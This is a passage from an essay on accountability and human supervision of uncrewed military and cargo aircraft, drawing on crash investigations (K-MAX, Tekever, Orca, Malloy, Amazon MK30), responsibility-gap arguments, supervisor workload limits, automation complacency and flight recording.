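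Commanders in Afghanistan suspended flights after the crash. FlightGlobal later reported that the K-MAX had flown for 16 hours in one week and that a senior Navy official thought it was ready to resume, but the final decision rested with the operational commander. This division is sensible because an engineer can judge whether the helicopter is fit to fly, while the commander can judge whether the supplies are worth the risk. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the Marines then changed the software, the weather briefings or the instructions for taking over. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Frequently Requested Records* lists many crash investigations but not this one. Anyone citing the K-MAX as a precedent should request the report and ask which corrections the Marines completed before flights resumed.

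### How responsibility spreads without a pilot

The tasking authority for a flight like this is accountable for deciding that the cargo was worth the risk and for making sure the planners had a current forecast. The supervisor is accountable for intervening in time, as far as her training, screen and orders allowed. According to JustHelicopters, Marines and Lockheed Martin staff shared the work on the K-MAX. For a mixed crew like this, the contract and the unit's orders should both specify who may take control and whether an officer can overrule a contractor.

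Maintainers have to look after the ground equipment as well as the aircraft. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) investigated a Tekever AR5, a fixed-wing surveillance drone, that lost its link when its control unit lost power. The AAIB traced the failure to someone disconnecting a laptop from the power network, which isolated the backup supply. The backup had limited endurance, and poor cable labels and wiring diagrams contributed to the problem. The drone flew in a holding pattern until the crew set up emergency communications and brought it home. The operator then improved the labels, diagrams and procedures and fitted a longer-lasting backup. The incident is also good evidence for holding after a lost link, at least for an aircraft with fuel to spare and no enemy nearby.

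The software developer is accountable for faults in the code and for telling users what the software cannot do. The K-MAX could still have been useful for resupply even if its software could not recover from some winds, as long as the crew knew which ones.

An accident involving a Phoenix Wings Orca cargo drone on 25 March 2025 involved both a software fault and a mistake by its operators. The drone was approaching a site next to Coventry Hospital in England, on a flight to prepare for a demonstration. It had a remote pilot and a safety pilot with a separate hand controller. AAIB (2025) found that the safety pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" at take-off. When the drone came within range of that controller, this setting and a software bug together caused the motors to lose power. The drone stalled, its emergency parachute was disabled, and it fell from 60 metres.

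Equipment intended to make the flight safer helped cause the crash. The ridge aircraft would have a similar weakness if a soldier at the pad held an abort device that came into range only during the approach. Testers should try that device in every switch position, and "abort" should never cut power in the air when someone is aboard.

The approving official answers for the evidence he accepted and the conditions he set. A Malloy T150, a cargo drone closely related to the Marines' TRUAS, crashed at South Scarle, England, in June 2023. While under manual control, it crossed its geofence, the electronic boundary of its permitted area, and switched itself to an automated mode. The pilot reduced the throttle, switched back to manual and lost control. AAIB (2024) found that the safety case behind the operator's authorisation lacked definitions and procedures for geofences, including what to do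 after a breach. It addressed its recommendation to the Civil Aviation Authority, which had granted the authorisation. The operator stopped using the manual mode and introduced standard phrases between the pilot and the ground-station operator.

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. This responsibility matters most when investigators cannot find one person whose mistake explains the harm.

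### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argue that advanced software can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and user may be unable to do either.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine, and rejected all three. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander does not control which target the weapon picks. Punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

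The usual view is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy an unmanned aircraft. An artillery commander cannot steer each shell, but he knows roughly how widely shells scatter and is responsible for firing them near a village. This argument is strong if the commander also knows how often the aircraft's software fails in the conditions where he sends it, but weaker if nobody knows. Software that recognises trucks well in one valley may do badly in the next, so a failure rate measured in one place may not hold in another.

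The K-MAX crash gives little support to the gap argument. The helicopter's designers programmed its behaviour in advance, and a change of wind is an ordinary hazard that planners and engineers can foresee. The investigators identified two human actions that would have prevented the crash. But the reply about commanders is incomplete here too, because blaming only the officer who deployed the helicopter would do nothing to fix the weather reports or prepare operators to take over sooner. Everyone involved shared responsibility, and the practical danger was that each could think his own share too small to act on.

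Responsibility for a wrongful strike is harder to assign. In the earlier example of software that looks for military trucks on a busy road, more than a quarter of the trucks it flags are civilian. A commander who knows this and lets the helicopter attack every flagged truck can foresee that it will hit civilians, and not knowing which trucks it will hit does not excuse the order.

Now suppose the tests showed only one error in 1,000, and the software failed on a new type of trailer that no test had included. The commander has a good defence because he studied the results, kept to the approved road and stopped the attacks at the first report of a mistake. The testers have to explain why they left out the trailer, but they may also have a good defence if it appeared on the road only that week. There may then be nobody who is criminally to blame, since an honest and reasonable mistake is not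 normally a war crime.

The law on commanders' responsibility for subordinates doesn't easily fill this gap. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent and suppress violations by people under their control, and software is not a person. A court would have to judge the commander's own order instead. The state can still compensate the victims and ground the aircraft without proving that any individual was at fault.

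Armed forces can also hold a commander accountable for harm he did not directly cause. In February 2024 a crewed Marine CH-53E helicopter crashed in California, killing five people. NTD's *Marine Corps Report Cites Pilot Error in Helicopter Crash That Killed 5* reports that the wing's commanding general later relieved the squadron's commander. The investigation had not found that the commander's actions directly caused the crash, but the general concluded that the commander had shown poor judgement and should have taken greater care. A force could apply the same standard to an officer who sends out unmanned aircraft with an overloaded supervisor. However, losing a command is a mild penalty for a wrongful death, so this does not fully answer Sparrow.

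### How many aircraft one person can supervise

A supervisor can be overloaded even if every aircraft works as designed. The simplest limit is

N = A/I + 1

where N is the number of aircraft, A is how long one can safely fly without attention, and I is how long each intervention takes. If an aircraft can be left alone for 12 minutes and an intervention takes three, the supervisor can attend to four others before she has to return to it, so the limit is five. During difficult landings both times might be six minutes, and the limit falls to two.

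If each aircraft can fly unattended for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of an operator's attention, it takes up 20 per cent of her time, so five aircraft keep her constantly busy. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested a similar task in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored and retargeted eight, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The researchers suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

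If that threshold holds for cargo aircraft, the limit falls from five aircraft to three on the easy part of the route, and from two to one during difficult landings. The threshold comes from simulated missiles and may not apply to helicopters, so a unit should measure its own times, including the time a supervisor needs to understand what each aircraft is doing. If gaining that understanding adds one minute to each three-minute intervention, even the simple formula allows only four aircraft.

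Several aircraft may also need a supervisor's attention at once. If each needs attention 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two of three will need it together about 10 per cent of the time, and at least two of five about 26 per cent. These figures will be higher if one gust front or jammer affects all the aircraft. An aircraft carrying troops or a casualty is probably safest with a supervisor who has no other aircraft during loading, take-off and landing.

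#### Trusting reliable software too much

A supervisor with enough time may still miss a failure because the software is nearly always right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers several flight-simulation tasks at once. An automated system monitored the engine gauges but sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about 82 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied during the session, but about 33 per cent when it stayed constant. In a further experiment, volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges did much better.

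The participants were volunteers in a laboratory, and an experienced supervisor might do better or, after hundreds of uneventful flights, worse. The result is still a good reason not to give the supervisor radio duty and paperwork during a landing. It also suggests that training should include failures at unpredictable moments, because a supervisor who practises only on announced test days will be expecting them.

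### Who can stop the fleet

The same software fault can bring down a second aircraft before anyone has understood the first crash. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during a test of new software. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register one drone as landed when it was 217 feet (66 metres) up, and the software cut power to the propellers. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to the other drone at 183 feet.

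In October 2025 two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Records from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, put the first collision at about 9.49 a.m. (*October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA*, 2025) and the second at about 9.58 (*October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, 2025). The NTSB and FAA both opened investigations (Fox Business, *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*). An association of aircraft owners and pilots, quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. Its members share the sky with drones and have an interest in strict rules, but the argument is reasonable. It is unclear from the times whether anyone at Amazon knew of the first collision before the second.

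Four minutes, or even nine, is too short for a meeting, so the supervisor should be able to stop every aircraft with the same software after one unexplained loss, without asking permission. Only a more senior officer should be able to release them. "Stop" has to mean something different for each load. Cargo aircraft on the ground stay there, and those in the air return by a route clear of the crash unless the fault makes returning more dangerous. An aircraft with a casualty aboard continues to the nearest safe site with a medic, and an armed aircraft makes no further attacks. The commander should not punish a supervisor for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or the next supervisor will wait too long.

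### Records that can explain a failure

Investigators need records of how an unmanned aircraft responded as well as the commands it received. A Tekever AR3 drone crashed at Aberporth Airport in Wales in March 2025 after suddenly pitching down and banking sharply. The manufacturer's safety department thought that a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface, had probably failed. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch notes that the system recorded commands from the ground station and the demands sent to the servos, but apparently not the positions the servos reached. Without those positions, investigators have to infer whether the servo moved as demanded.

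A useful flight record shows each command, when it arrived and what the aircraft did. It also shows who had control at every moment, what was on the supervisor's screen, and the position of every switch on every controller. The K-MAX crash is a reason to record the forecast and measured wind too. Some of this data should be sent to the ground during the flight, because the aircraft may burn or be captured. A protected onboard recorder should keep the rest and cover periods when the link is down.

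Crewed aircraft have the same problem. Investigators of the California crash could not read some of the onboard flight data or establish the exact weather, so they used simulations to fill the gaps. 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing's *Third MAW completes February 2024 CH-53E mishap investigation* says the wing changed its policy and training afterwards, and that the public can read a redacted report. Publishing similar reports on unmanned crashes would help other units, even when nobody was hurt.

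The Marine Corps may hold both a safety investigation and a command investigation into one accident. In an interview transcript from U.S. Marine Corps (2018), an investigator describes telling a witness that the two have different objectives. The safety investigation is privileged, and commanders cannot remove that protection from the witness's statements to its board. Confidentiality encourages people to admit mistakes, but it means the command investigation must gather its own evidence. Before deployment, a force should agree with its contractors that both investigations will receive the flight data, including data on the manufacturer's servers.

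Some accident investigations take longer than a unit can wait. A Malloy T600XL caught fire in the air during a development test flight in April 2025. A year later, the AAIB's *Anniversary Statement* (2026) said the investigation was complete but the final report was still to come. Until such a report is published, the official who approved a similar aircraft has to decide whether to ground it, restrict it or keep flying it, and should record the reasons.

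### Training and renewed approval

Everyone with a part in the flight should train together at least once on the equipment they will use. For the ridge, this means the supervisor, the soldiers at the pad and the battery crew. They should practise responding to a cut link, a blocked pad, a disagreement over an abort and a controller in the wrong position. The supervisor should also practise taking over late, with the aircraft already unstable, because that is when the K-MAX operators had to act. She should do this in a simulator, since she may learn that she cannot save the aircraft after a certain point.

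Training and approval have to follow each software change. After the December 2024 crashes, Amazon revised the MK30's software, including how the drone senses altitude. DroneXL (2025) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration approved the updates on 12 March 2025. Amazon said multiple sensor inputs now prevented a false lidar reading from causing an accident, but its spokesperson gave no details. A military approver should insist on such details, even though a company may keep them from the press.

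The MK30 also shows why hardware changes matter. Claims Journal reports that it lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had. Bloomberg attributed the lidar's false reading to rain, but FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, says there was no rain in the area that day. If the approver accepts the wrong cause, he may ban flights in rain and leave the fault in place. The new software should therefore have to pass a replay of the recorded failure and tests under other conditions that could produce the same false reading.

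After that, the unit can fly the new version with cargo before it carries a person. Flights on the old version still count as evidence for the motors and the airframe, but not for any function the update changed. Correcting a menu's spelling may need only a short review, but a change to landing, lost-link behaviour or target selection should suspend the approval until somebody has repeated the relevant tests.

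Any extension, or any change in role, route, sensor or number of aircraft per supervisor, should also trigger a review. The K-MAX went to Afghanistan on a six-month approval, and by the time of the crash it had extra fuel tanks, return loads and no end date. As far as the accounts show, none of those changes caused the crash, but together they made the operation different from the one Shannon had approved. An expiry date would have required somebody to review it.

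### Signs that supervision has become nominal

Timing is the easiest way to check whether a supervisor is reviewing proposals properly. If she needs 30 seconds to study a proposed landing site and approves most of them in four, she is not studying them. A record with no refusals can also be suspicious. Suppose tests suggest that the software proposes a bad site 2 per cent of the time, and the supervisor has approved 200 proposals in a row. At that rate, the chance that all 200 were good is under 2 per cent. Either the software is better than the tests suggested, or she has approved bad sites that happened not to cause an accident.

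The unit can find out which by putting simulated bad sites into her training sessions without warning and counting how many she rejects. It should also ask her, partway through a routine flight, where each aircraft is going next and what it will do if the link fails. If she has to look up the answers, she probably has too many aircraft or too many other duties.

Other signs are in the unit's orders and habits. The supervisor may need a senior officer's permission to abort, or her abort button may not have been tested since the last software update. She may silence alarms in batches, or see only a "safe" label without any image to check. Commanders may praise crews for finishing every delivery and ask for explanations only when somebody stops one. In such a unit, adding a second supervisor to watch the first will not help much until the commander gives both of them the time, information and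 authority to say no.
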